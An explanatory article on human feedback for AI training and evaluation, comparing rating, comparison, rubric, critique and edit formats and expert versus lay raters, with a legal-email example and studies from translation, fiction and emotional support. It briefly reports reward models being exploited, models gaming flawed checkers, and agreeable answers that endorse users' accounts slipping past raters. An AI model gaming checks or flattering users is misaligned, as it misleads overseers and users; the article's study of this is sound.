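# Expert and non-expert feedback formats for training and evaluating AI systems

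## What human feedback is and how it becomes a signal

Human feedback is a record of what people thought of an AI system's outputs. Developers use it to train systems, by rewarding the kind of output that people rated highly, and to test them, by counting how often people judged one system's output better than another's. The people who judge the outputs are called raters, or in research papers, annotators or labelers. A rater may be an expert, with training and practice in the subject of the output, or may have no special knowledge of it. Raters record their judgements in different feedback formats, such as a score out of five, a choice between two answers, or a page of comments. The choice of rater and format both limit what a developer can learn from an hour of a rater's time.

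### From a judgement to a trained model or a ranking

Developers first sample outputs from a language model, collecting one or more for each prompt in a set. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the simplest form of what follows in four steps. Annotators rank the outputs. Where several annotators judged the same outputs, the developers combine their judgements, for instance by majority. They then use the combined rankings to train a reward model, a second model that can score any output. Finally, they adjust the original model to produce higher-scoring outputs. This last step is reinforcement learning, or training by reward, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

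*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. The data included sample answers for about 13,000 prompts and the contractors' rankings of model outputs for about 33,000. The reward model then scored outputs for 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

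A small number of people can therefore influence a great deal of training, and their blind spots affect outputs that none of them ever read. Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure aligned the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and themselves. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) adds that a reward model imitates human approval, which differs from human benefit, and that training can exploit the difference.

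Some methods skip the reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes one, Direct Preference Optimization, which further trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. When the aim is to test systems rather than train them, the judgements can go directly into a ranking, as they do on Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models.

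*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models, which are used in training, do the same job as evaluation metrics, since both take in a text and return a measure of its quality. Yet citations between the two fields make up less than 10% of the total. Casper and colleagues warn that when human approval serves as both the training signal and the test, failures in the two will be correlated. Raters who missed a kind of error during training will probably miss it again in the test, so the score won't reflect it.

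For some tasks, a program can replace the rater. Lambert notes that in mathematics the preferred output can be the one with the correct answer. Developers can also run computer code against test cases. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, calls this direct verification and warns that models sometimes learn to exploit flaws in the checker. No such checker exists for a letter of legal advice. An automated grader, which is a language model used in place of the rater, can judge the letter, but someone who knows the relevant law still has to check whether its verdicts are right. This is the main reason to pay for expert feedback.

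### One email in six formats

Suppose a small investment firm holds a warrant, which is a right to buy shares in a company at a fixed price, and asks its advisers when the warrant expires. Under the expiry clause, the warrant ends on 30 June 2029 or when a sale of the company closes, whichever comes first. A buyer has signed an agreement to acquire the company and expects to close in March 2027. An AI system drafts a courteous, short and well laid out reply, which tells the client that it can use the warrant at any time until 30 June 2029. That date is in the clause, but it is the wrong answer because the sale is expected to close first, and a client who relied on it could lose the right without noticing. The same system has also produced a stiff, repetitive draft that correctly warns that the warrant ends when the sale closes.

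A lay reader and a lawyer each judge the polished draft, with the warrant at hand. They could use any of six formats. A rating is a score for one output on a fixed scale. A comparison is a choice of the better of two outputs (a ranking puts more than two in order). A rubric is a list of criteria written in advance; the rater scores each one and adds up the scores. A critique is a written account of what is right and wrong with the output. A marked error is a highlight on the faulty words, and an edit is the rater's corrected version of the output.

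| Format | Lay reader's record | Lawyer's record | Missing from the lawyer's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, 1 to 5 | 5 | 1 | What is wrong, and where |
| Comparison | Polished draft is better | Clumsy draft is better | By how much, and whether the winner is fit to send |
| Rubric, five criteria at one point each | 5 out of 5 | 4 out of 5 | In the total: that the lost point is the one that matters |
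| Critique | "Friendly and clear. Answers the question." | "Overlooks the sale. The warrant ends at closing." | A number that a developer can average or rank |
| Marked error | Nothing marked | "until 30 June 2029" | The correct date, and the sale that the draft never mentions |
| Edit | A shorter greeting | A new date and a sentence about the sale | The reason for the change |

The lawyer knows the same thing in every row, but the formats differ in how much of it reaches the developer. On the sample scale that Lambert gives, a 1 stands for "incorrect or unhelpful", so a wrong date and a useless reply get the same mark. The comparison records even less. A lawyer who rejects the polished draft because it could make the client lose its shares leaves the same record as one who rejects it over a comma. Some developers also ask how strong the preference is. Lambert describes early work that used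 an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, and then reduced each rating to a win or loss before training the reward model.

The rubric's total has a different weakness. A draft with a fatal error can still score well by earning four points for politeness, unless whoever wrote the rubric gave the expiry date more weight. If the criterion is only that the email "states an expiry date", the polished draft meets that too, even if the date is wrong.

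Critiques and edits carry the most information but are harder to use. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) arranges training methods by how far they compress language, from methods that keep the whole critique to methods that reduce it to a single number. At the uncompressed end, developers train a model on the original prompt, a critique of the first answer, and the revised answer. This risks teaching the model to follow critiques even when they are wrong, and a confident lay reader can easily write a wrong one. With an edit, developers can train the model to imitate the new text or treat the edit as a comparison in which the corrected version is preferred. Casper and colleagues note that corrections take relatively high effort and depend on the evaluator's skill.

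The survey on complex feedback tried to measure how much scores and written comments add to a bare preference. It used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several annotators gave all three for the same pairs of outputs. One annotator's preference alone held most of the information needed to predict the majority's preference, and scores and comments added only a little. This result understates the value of comments, because the thing to predict was itself a preference. When the researchers instead predicted how strongly the annotator preferred one answer, the comments supplied about 0.89 bits of information beyond the preference (one bit settles an even yes-or-no question), compared with roughly zero when the comments were shuffled among annotators. Neither test measured whether the comments located real errors.

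### Three things that people call expertise

The advice to "use expert raters" doesn't specify what kind of expertise the raters need. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews in which people who evaluate generated text were unclear about which kind their own raters needed. At least three kinds are relevant.

The lawyer can see that the sale brings the expiry forward because they know the subject. Much of that knowledge may be tacit, meaning the lawyer sees the problem at once but struggles to explain how they saw it.

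Skill at rating is separate from expertise in the subject. Someone who has scored ten thousand chatbot answers can tell a 3 from a 4 and will give the same email the same score next week, while a lawyer on a first day of rating may give only 1s and 5s. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) reports that novice annotators typically introduce more variance, and that feedback, chosen examples and repetition make them more consistent. But that training doesn't teach them to read an expiry clause. Screening tests don't necessarily select for legal knowledge either. Casper and colleagues describe OpenAI as selecting raters for agreement with the researchers' own judgements, and a test like that would select a lawyer only by chance.

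A rater can also have standing as a member of the intended audience. The client may know no law and may never have rated anything, but is the authority on whether the email made sense to them. Coyne's paper gives a philosophical argument for this. A rater needs some credentials, such as first-hand knowledge or expertise, for their judgement to count as evidence on a factual matter, but can supply evidence of what a community believes or prefers simply by belonging to a representative pool. Coyne also argues that such a pool can have a degree of authority over how a system behaves, provided the developers consent to it. He recommends breaking the rating task into separate dimensions and treating each on its own terms. For the warrant email, lawyers would rate the date, and clients would rate the tone and clarity.

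Lay people's reactions to legal advice should not be used to decide whether it is legally sound. *Objection Overruled!* (2024) found that lay people who did not know the source were significantly more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than on advice from lawyers. One explanation offered in the paper is that participants mistook complex language for good advice, but the experiments did not test this. The finding doesn't show that the model's advice was worse, but it does show that willingness to act depends on something other than knowing the advice came from a lawyer. A developer who trained a model on that willingness would reinforce whatever produced it.

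### Agreement, validity and the value of an hour

Developers can judge a feedback format, or a group of raters, by its reliability, validity and usefulness. Reliability is how far repeated judgements of the same output agree. Validity is how far the judgements track the quality the developer wants to measure. Usefulness is how much an hour of rater time contributes to training or evaluation.

Reliable ratings are not necessarily valid, though people often confuse the two. If ten lay readers all score the polished draft of the warrant email 5, they agree perfectly, but all ten have approved a wrong date. In measurement theory terms, Chehbouni and colleagues explain, random errors, which vary from one measurement to the next, are a problem of reliability, while systematic errors are a problem of validity. Hiring ninety more lay readers would not help, because averaging removes only random errors.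 The ten scores may still be a perfectly valid measure of whether the email is pleasant and clear. *Position* (2025), which treats AI evaluation as a problem of social science measurement, makes the general point that a measurement shown to be valid in one context may not be valid in another.

Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. Expert feedback can also be unreliable. *Counting on Consensus* warns that a uniform group of experts may agree closely because they share biases, and that experts from more varied backgrounds may not agree at all. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians and the author judged the same 50 AI responses without knowing which model had written them. Agreement across the three was substantial (0.64 on a scale where 0 is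 chance and 1 is perfect), but one clinician found 52% of the responses appropriate and the other 70%. An automated grader that matched the second clinician exactly would seem too lenient to the first.

A better test of validity is to change the output and check whether the score responds correctly. A score for the email's legal accuracy should change when someone corrects the date, but not when someone rewrites the greeting. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) applies this test to seven automated graders in four domains and finds them very stable under harmless edits (0.945) but much less responsive to edits that changed the quality being graded (0.319). In the same paper, a predictor given only the surface form of the answers reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of test questions for chatbots. The voters may well have read the content, since good form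 and good content often go together, but matching two-thirds of their votes doesn't show that a grader assessed the content.

The price of human feedback varies enormously. Lambert describes a preference data contract worth about $500,000, delivered over some six weeks, as a smaller one. He expects developers to discard more of the data from early batches than from later ones. In *LexRubric* (2026), legal experts scored answers against a rubric for about $1.50 per answer, or roughly $221 in total for three experts who each scored 50 answers. A lawyer who bills $300 an hour charges $1.50 for 18 seconds of work.

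In the warrant email example, the lawyer spends nearly all the time reading the warrant. Once the lawyer has found the error, writing "1" takes a second and writing a sentence about the sale takes perhaps thirty. This seems to favour richer formats when reading is slow, but only if the developer can use the sentence. The survey on complex feedback finds that training pipelines often reduce critiques to a score or a preference. Direct evidence from experts is recent. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons for *JudgmentBench* from practising attorneys on the same 30 legal tasks. They describe it as the first public dataset in a high-expertise field to draw both kinds of judgement from one pool of experts.

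## Choosing whose judgement to collect

A developer who wants the warrant email judged could ask a lawyer, someone who rates chatbot answers for a living, or the client. Each would judge it honestly, but their judgements would probably differ. Which one to collect depends on how the developer plans to use it.

### What the judgement is for

Coyne separates three roles for raters: extension, evidence and authority. Under extension, raters stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge every output themselves. A good rater predicts the designers' verdict, and the designers can overrule any rater they disagree with. Raters who supply evidence may know something the designers don't, so a surprising answer gives the designers a reason to change their minds. Under authority, a representative group settles a question on which reasonable people disagree, and the designers follow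 the result even if they would have chosen differently.

Suppose the developer asks whether the warrant email is "helpful". Each role turns that into a different question for different people.

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | What to do when raters disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who reproduce the advisory firm's own verdicts | "Does this fit our house style?" | Go with the majority, or with the firm |
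| Evidence about a fact | Lawyers who work with warrants | "Given what you know, is the expiry date right?" | Assume that someone is wrong; a majority is usually good enough |
| Evidence about a group | A representative sample of clients | "Would most clients find this clear?" | Keep the split, because the split is the finding |
| Authority | A randomly chosen panel of the public | "Should an AI system answer questions about legal deadlines?" | Apply a voting rule that people accept as fair |

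Coyne's example of authority is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a fact, but whether a chatbot should decline to answer is a question of legitimacy, and he thinks the public should have a say in it.

Developers often mix the roles. OpenAI screened InstructGPT raters for agreement with its researchers, using a soft threshold of 75%. This makes sense when raters are meant to extend the researchers' judgement, but the same filter would remove the one lawyer in a group checking a date who noticed that the researchers' label was wrong. Anthropic chose its early raters mainly for the sophistication of their conversations with the model and let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. But it also ran a chat channel for discussing hard cases, which in Coyne's view made their judgement less independent, though perhaps unavoidably.

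Vague instructions also make raters guess what standard to apply. A rater told to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" could use company policy, public opinion or a personal view, and different raters will guess differently. Coyne suspects this explains some of the low agreement researchers often find among raters. His argument is conceptual and he doesn't test it, but he calls for experiments on how instructions change what raters do.

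### Professionals and crowds on the same translations

Before chatbots were common, machine translation researchers measured how much goes wrong when non-experts judge questions that call for experts. In 2018 a research team claimed that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) pointed out that the judgements came from bilingual crowd workers, and that the team had published no details of the workers' linguistic expertise. It also cited an earlier project, covering 11 languages, in which crowd workers gave machine translations higher marks than professional translators did and corrected very little when invited to edit. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) examined similar claims from a 2019 competition by having translators and non-translators judge the same texts.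 The non-translators all had an advanced command of the source language, so the comparison separated translation skill from knowledge of the language.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) ran the largest of these comparisons in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They had crowd workers and professional translators score the same human and machine translations in the same format, a scale from 0 to 6. There were ten sets of translations from English into German and ten from Chinese into English. For German, the professionals ranked the three human translations highest, at 5.16, 4.90 and 4.32, and gave the best machine translation 3.95. The crowd gave the best machine translation 5.11 and ranked one of the human translations below two machine translations. For Chinese, the professionals ranked the two human translations first and second, while the crowd ranked a machine translation first and one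 of the human translations seventh.

The professionals' scores also varied more than the crowd's. Across the ten German sets, the professionals' averages ranged from 3.32 to 5.16, while the crowd's ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, all close to perfect. Each crowd score rested on one rating per segment and each professional score on three, but the averages cover more than a thousand segments, so random noise can't explain much of the difference.

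Professional translators might simply prefer the way professional translators write. Freitag and colleagues had a separate group of six professionals mark and classify individual errors, and that group also ranked the human translations highest. This is only weak evidence against such a preference, because the group belonged to the same profession. Using a partly professional pool does not guarantee sound judgements either. In the original competition, a mix of researchers and translators rated the same German texts on a scale from 0 to 100 and ranked one of the human translations last of ten.

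The field has since switched to error marking by professionals, which *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) describes as the gold standard in the competition's tests of automatic metrics. For the 2022 round, Google paid 11 professional translators to mark errors for the German and Chinese pairs.

### Confident prose and missed errors

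Some crowd raters miss errors because they lack the knowledge to see them, but a text's tone also affects how many they catch. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowd workers marked each text for errors, and the three researchers carefully labelled 300 examples for each type of error as a check. The crowd missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the text sounded confident. When the text sounded hesitant, the crowd reported more factual errors than in ordinary texts, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because the hesitant texts were shorter and claimed less.

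In another part of the study, crowd workers sometimes saw a response that belonged to a different prompt. They rated it below the response beside it more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked it as less factually accurate, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. They seem to have formed an overall impression and then chosen the individual ratings to match. The same habit would raise the accuracy ratings of the polished warrant email because of its courteous tone and tidy layout.

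The "experts" in this study were the researchers, who knew the hypothesis and had no special training in the subjects of the texts, but had time and a reason to check. The study is therefore better evidence for hiring careful people and paying them to look things up than for hiring specialists. Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, several examples and a trained, knowledgeable group of raters, which they expect would reduce the problem but not remove it.

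### Readers of fiction

Readers can check a translation or a date against a source text, but they have nothing equivalent for fiction. So when trained and ordinary readers disagree about a story, it's less obvious that the ordinary readers are wrong.

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading US graduate writing programmes to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) got the same assignment, with the same 20 sample passages and description of the author's style. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was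 which. In some trials they chose the better-written excerpt, and in others they chose the one closer to the author's style, with an original passage for reference.

The results below are odds ratios, the odds of choosing the AI excerpt divided by the odds of choosing the human one. A value above 1 favours the AI.

| | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Style, before fine-tuning | 0.16 | 1.06 (no clear preference) |
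| Quality, before fine-tuning | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| Style, after fine-tuning | 8.16 | 16.65 |
| Quality, after fine-tuning | 1.87 | 5.42 |

These ratios make the readers' preferences look stronger than they were. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the other excerpt. With only two options, the second odds are the inverse of the first, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. The ratios of 8.16, 1.87 and 0.13 correspond to trained readers choosing the AI excerpt about 74%, about 58% and a little over a quarter of the time, respectively.

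Before fine-tuning, a developer would have reached opposite conclusions about quality depending on which group they asked. Agreement on quality was also higher among the trained readers, at 0.41, than among the general readers, at 0.08, which is barely above chance. The general readers leaned towards the AI as a group, but one reader's choice was almost no help in predicting another's.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) looked at the reasons the same 28 trained readers and 131 lay judges gave. The lay judges praised writing that "flows well" or was easy to follow. One complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace. That's fine as a statement of taste, but it's a mistake as a judgement of how well the text imitates Wallace, because the reader didn't know he was known for very long sentences. The trained readers wrote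 longer explanations (126 words on average against 79), quoted particular lines more often and objected to passages that overexplained.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon settled each pair of excerpts by majority vote. Before fine-tuning, the trained readers preferred the human excerpt on quality in 82.7% of pairs and the lay judges in 44.0%, a gap of 38.7 percentage points. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI and the gap was 6.7 points, too small to distinguish from chance with 90 pairs. On style, the gap fell from 19.3 points to about zero. This is not independent confirmation of the larger study, because the trained readers were the same people and the excerpts also appear to be the same. In the larger study, which had thousands of individual choices, general readers still favoured the fine-tuned AI on quality by a clearly wider margin than trained readers did, 70% against 58%.

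Before fine-tuning, the trained readers strongly disfavoured the AI excerpts that an automatic detector scored as most machine-like, while general readers minded much less. Clichés explained part of the trained readers' reaction (about 16% of the effect, by one estimate). The detector flagged 97% of the AI excerpts before fine-tuning and 3% afterwards. Fine-tuning removed many of the habits that the trained readers had noticed and the general readers hadn't. So the value of an expert depends on what is wrong with the outputs, and it can change when the model does. A developer who worked out in 2024 whether experts were worth the money would need to check again with today's models.

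The trained readers had also written the human excerpts, so when they judged each other's work they may have been rewarding habits learned in the same programmes. A literary magazine might want those habits, but a publisher trying to predict sales would do better to ask the general readers.

### Warmth and agreement in emotional support

The raters in *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) faced a harder case, in which a response can feel good to read while doing something a clinician would want to know about. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Luna about 3,000 Reddit posts from people venting or seeking advice. The model answered each post three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other language models scored the answers on how much they comforted the person, offered another way of seeing the situation, or endorsed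 the person's account of what happened and who was to blame.

Both personas were more comforting than the default. The friend agreed with the poster's account more often and offered fewer alternative explanations, while the therapist agreed less often and offered more. If a poster wrote that a colleague had ignored them out of spite, the friend might call the colleague cruel, while the therapist might suggest there could be other reasons.

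The researchers then showed 90 of these answers to 94 American adults recruited online. These lay raters scored helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, giving the default 2.73, the friend 2.87 and the therapist 2.78, differences too small to matter. Their ratings of how desirable the answers were didn't clearly separate the personas either. Two annotators with clinical training coded 60 of the answers for the same behaviours. Both annotators saw endorsement in 30 instances, and a majority of the lay raters caught 18 of these, or 60%. The lay raters seldom reported endorsement that wasn't there, and they could often tell which answers came from the "therapist". Most importantly, their checklist asked about endorsement directly, so a more specific question didn't stop them from missing it.

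The evidence is limited in several ways. The lay raters were reading about other people's troubles, and someone in distress might react differently to an answer about their own. With only 30 instances, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The two clinically trained annotators agreed only weakly about endorsement (0.40), and the 30 instances are the ones on which they did agree. These were probably the more obvious cases, so lay raters would probably do worse on the rest. Nobody measured harm, and Chi and colleagues note that endorsing someone's account can be the right response if they have been treated unfairly.

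Still, a developer who had only the helpfulness scores would conclude that the two personas were interchangeable. Hosking and colleagues found much the same failure, though the agreeable quality in their case was confident prose rather than warmth.

### When the expert deserves to be believed

The comparisons so far have mostly measured other people against experts, which is only fair if the experts are right. Kahneman and Klein (2009) examined when experts' intuition can be trusted in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, and Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, who often made good decisions under pressure without comparing options. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed, concluding that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the expert has had the chance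 to learn those regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, are stricter about the learning, which they say requires immediate and accurate feedback.

Many respected professions don't meet both conditions. The course notes *Expertise* point out that recruiters usually don't see how their choices turn out, and judges don't get rapid feedback on their parole decisions. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1954 review of about 20 studies in which simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes better than people, mostly clinical psychologists, in almost every case.

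Experts make errors partly because they weigh the same information inconsistently. In a 1970 study, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality test scores, and the researcher built a formula for each clinician that imitated how that person weighed the scores. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians. Each formula added nothing to the clinician's knowledge, but it applied the same weights every time.

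Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. The training school's results showed that his assessments were close to worthless, but he still felt certain. Some writers in the fiction study had a milder version of this experience. After learning which excerpts they had preferred, many said they could no longer reliably tell good AI writing from human writing, and one worried about having looked mainly for readability.

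The lawyer in the warrant example does reasonably well by these standards, though not on every question. Expiry clauses follow conventions, so the environment is regular. Feedback is slow, because a misread clause may cause no trouble for years, or ever. But the lawyer doesn't have to rely on intuition, because they can point to the words "whichever comes first" and to the expected closing date, and another lawyer can check the reasoning. If the developer asked whether the sale would close in March 2027, the lawyer's answer would be a forecast, and experience in reading contracts would help much less. Translators, like the lawyer, can support their judgements by pointing to the text. The clinical annotators are in a weaker position on the question that matters most, because counsellors see what a client says next but rarely learn what a different response would have led to.

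A qualification alone doesn't establish that someone is an expert. Kahneman and Klein note that researchers usually identify experts by asking their peers, which works only if the peers agree and there is some evidence that their consensus reflects actual performance. A developer can get this kind of evidence by giving candidate experts a few items with known answers before hiring them.

### A procedure, with a small pilot

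1. Write down what the judgement will be used for, and split it into separate questions. For the warrant email these might be whether the date is right, whether a client would understand it, and whether it sounds like the firm.

2. For each question, decide what would settle it. If the answer is in a document or depends on specialist knowledge, start with experts. If it lies in the reaction of the audience, ask the audience. If it's the firm's own preference, train raters on examples of the firm's decisions and check that they can predict new ones. If it's a contested matter of policy, a representative panel is appropriate only if the developer is willing to be bound by it.

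3. Where experts look like the right choice, ask whether they have worked in a regular environment and found out when they were wrong. If they haven't, ask for reasons that someone else can check, and give less weight to quick impressions.

4. Run a pilot in which two groups judge the same items. The obvious pair is the experts and the cheapest group that might do. Give both groups the same format, instructions and documents, with the same number of ratings per item, and hide where each item came from. Otherwise a difference between the groups could come from the setup.

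The developer should plant errors in some of the items. For example, the developer could take 60 emails about warrants, all with correct dates, and change the date in 30 of them. Half of the altered emails and half of the unaltered ones should have a confident tone, and the rest a hesitant one, so that tone and accuracy vary independently. The developer then knows the right answers without relying on either group's opinion. The unaltered emails are needed because a rater who rejects everything would catch every error. As the emotional-support study shows, 30 errors will give only a rough estimate, enough to distinguish a group that catches nearly all of them from one that catches half, but not 60% from 70%.

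5. Compare the groups one question at a time. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the lawyers catch 29 of the 30 wrong dates and the ordinary raters 17, and that most of the 13 they miss are in confident emails. More raters of the same kind would share that weakness, so train the ordinary raters for an hour on how expiry clauses work and test them on fresh items. If they now catch 28, trained raters may be good enough for routine emails. If they catch 19, the date needs a lawyer, or at least raters working with some form of assistance.

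If the groups agree closely and both pass the planted items, the cheaper one is the better choice. The saving can be large. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid trained readers $75 for ten quality comparisons and general readers about $15 an hour, so a general reader would have had to spend about half an hour on each comparison to cost as much.

Differences on questions with no planted answer need more care. If lawyers prefer the stiff draft and clients prefer the friendly one, and both drafts have the right date, the clients haven't made a mistake. The developer can ask people in both groups to explain their choice in a sentence or two. If the reason rests on a checkable mistake, like the complaint about Wallace's long sentences, that counts against the judgement. If it rests on taste, the developer needs to return to step 2 and consider whose taste the system is meant to serve. If the experts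 disagree with each other as much as they do with everyone else, the question may be badly worded or the field unsettled, and hiring more experts won't show which.

6. Assign each question to the group that earned it, and keep the results apart. Chi and colleagues recommend something similar for emotional support, with user ratings for how an answer feels and clinically informed checks for what it does. For the warrant email, a high score from clients for clarity could then never make up for a wrong date.

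7. Repeat the pilot when the model changes substantially. Keep the planted errors, but add fresh outputs and look for new kinds of mistake, because a group that could spot the old model's faults may not notice the new one's.

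## Scoring one output or comparing several

A lawyer who has read the warrant can score each draft of the email on its own or pick the better of two drafts. Developers use different mathematics to turn scores and comparisons into rewards, and the two formats can favour different drafts.

### How each judgement becomes a number

Scores are the simpler case, because they are already numbers. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, asked for scores from 1 to 7, rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, and trained a reward model to predict them. Training makes a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Here the loss is the average squared gap between the prediction and the score:

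loss = average of (σ(f(x, y)) − a)²

In this formula x is the prompt, y is the response, f is the reward model's raw output and a is the rescaled human score. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the lawyer gives the polished draft a 1, which rescales to 0, and the reward model predicts 0.8, the loss for that draft is 0.64. A prediction of 0.1 would reduce the loss to 0.01. The method treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 6 to 7, and one lawyer's 5 as equal to another's.

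A comparison has no number attached, so the developer has to infer one. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each output a utility u, a number standing for its quality, and relates utilities to choices like this:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

Two outputs with equal utility each win half the time. Rearranging the formula gives u_A − u_B = ln(P/(1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds. Suppose 40 lawyers compare the clumsy draft (A) with the polished one (B), and 30 choose A. The odds are 3 to 1, so the utility difference is ln 3, or about 1.10. Only differences matter, since adding 100 to both utilities leaves P unchanged. Differences also add up, so if B beats a third draft by 3 to 1, A should beat that draft by 9 to 1.

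Developers rarely have 40 verdicts on one pair. Most preference datasets contain a single comparison for each pair, so there is no proportion to work from. The reward model has to generalise from thousands of different pairs, and the loss for each pair is:

loss = −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here r is the reward, y_w the winning response and y_l the losing one. If the reward model scores the winner 1.10 higher than the loser, the loss is −ln 0.75, or 0.29. If it scores the loser 1.10 higher, the loss is 1.39. Training lowers this loss, so it raises the winner's reward relative to the loser's.

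Rewards from a model trained on comparisons have no fixed zero. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) trained some reward models on scores and others on comparisons. The model trained on scores usually gave values between 0 and 4, where 3 meant "mostly helpful". The best model trained on comparisons gave values from −33.50 to about 2.65, which could be interpreted only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. A developer can therefore use the score-trained model to discard every answer below "mostly helpful", but can use the comparison-trained model only to pick the best of several answers to a prompt, even if all of them are bad.

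### When comparing beats scoring

The argument for comparison goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 paper "A law of comparative judgment." In his model, each item has a true quality, and a person comparing two items perceives the difference in quality plus random noise, then reports only which item seemed better. People mix up similar items more often than very different ones, so the proportion of choices shows how far apart two items are, even though nobody has scored either one. If the noise follows a bell curve, a 75% win rate means the difference is about 0.67 standard deviations of the noise.

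Some people score generously and others harshly, and the same person's standard can drift over an afternoon. Comparing outputs avoids these problems because the rater doesn't need a steady idea of what a score of 4 means. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) treat this as the main attraction of comparison. They also give the obvious argument against it, which is that a score from 0 to 100 carries far more information than a choice between two items. A developer can always turn scores into comparisons by checking which is higher, so if people compared items by scoring each one in their heads, asking for the comparison directly could never help.

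The researchers tested this on seven tasks, with 100 crowd workers per task. They randomly assigned each worker to score the items or compare them in pairs, then turned the scores into comparisons and counted mistakes.

| Task | Wrong when comparing | Wrong when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
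| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

The last two tasks had no true answer, so those rows show how often workers disagreed with each other. Comparing did better than scoring on every task, though by very different margins. When workers estimated the distances between cities, their estimates ordered pairs little better than chance, yet they got most of the direct comparisons right. People evidently don't compare two items by scoring each one and subtracting.

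Comparisons can produce fewer mistakes per judgement than scores, but each one carries less information, so a lower error rate alone doesn't make comparison the better format. Shah and colleagues found that the error in the final quality estimates depends on the number of items and judgements in the same way for both formats, apart from constant factors. Which format is better therefore depends on how noisy one comparison is relative to one score, not on how much data is collected.

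Shah and colleagues' experiments fit this. They repeatedly drew five workers from each format and estimated the true values from their answers. For distances, where comparing had been much more accurate, the squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For spelling mistakes, where the two formats were similarly noisy, scores did slightly better (0.350 against 0.358). They recommend collecting a few judgements in both formats on items with known answers, measuring the noise in each, and then choosing a format.

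That advice is more useful to someone hiring experts than the finding that comparison did better, because the workers were not specialists and the items took seconds to look at. For the warrant email, comparing drafts takes little extra time, since the lawyer reads the warrant once and each draft is short. Comparing two 40-page reports could take nearly twice as long as scoring one.

A developer who chooses comparisons must also decide which pairs to show. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) analyses several designs. Comparing every item with every other works well, and so does comparing every item with one common reference. A chain, in which the first item is compared with the second, the second with the third and so on, works badly because errors build up along it. Its worst-case squared error grows with at least the cube of the number of items,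 instead of the square as in the other two designs. In experiments that tested five designs with crowd workers, the chain generally did worst.

### When scores and comparisons disagree

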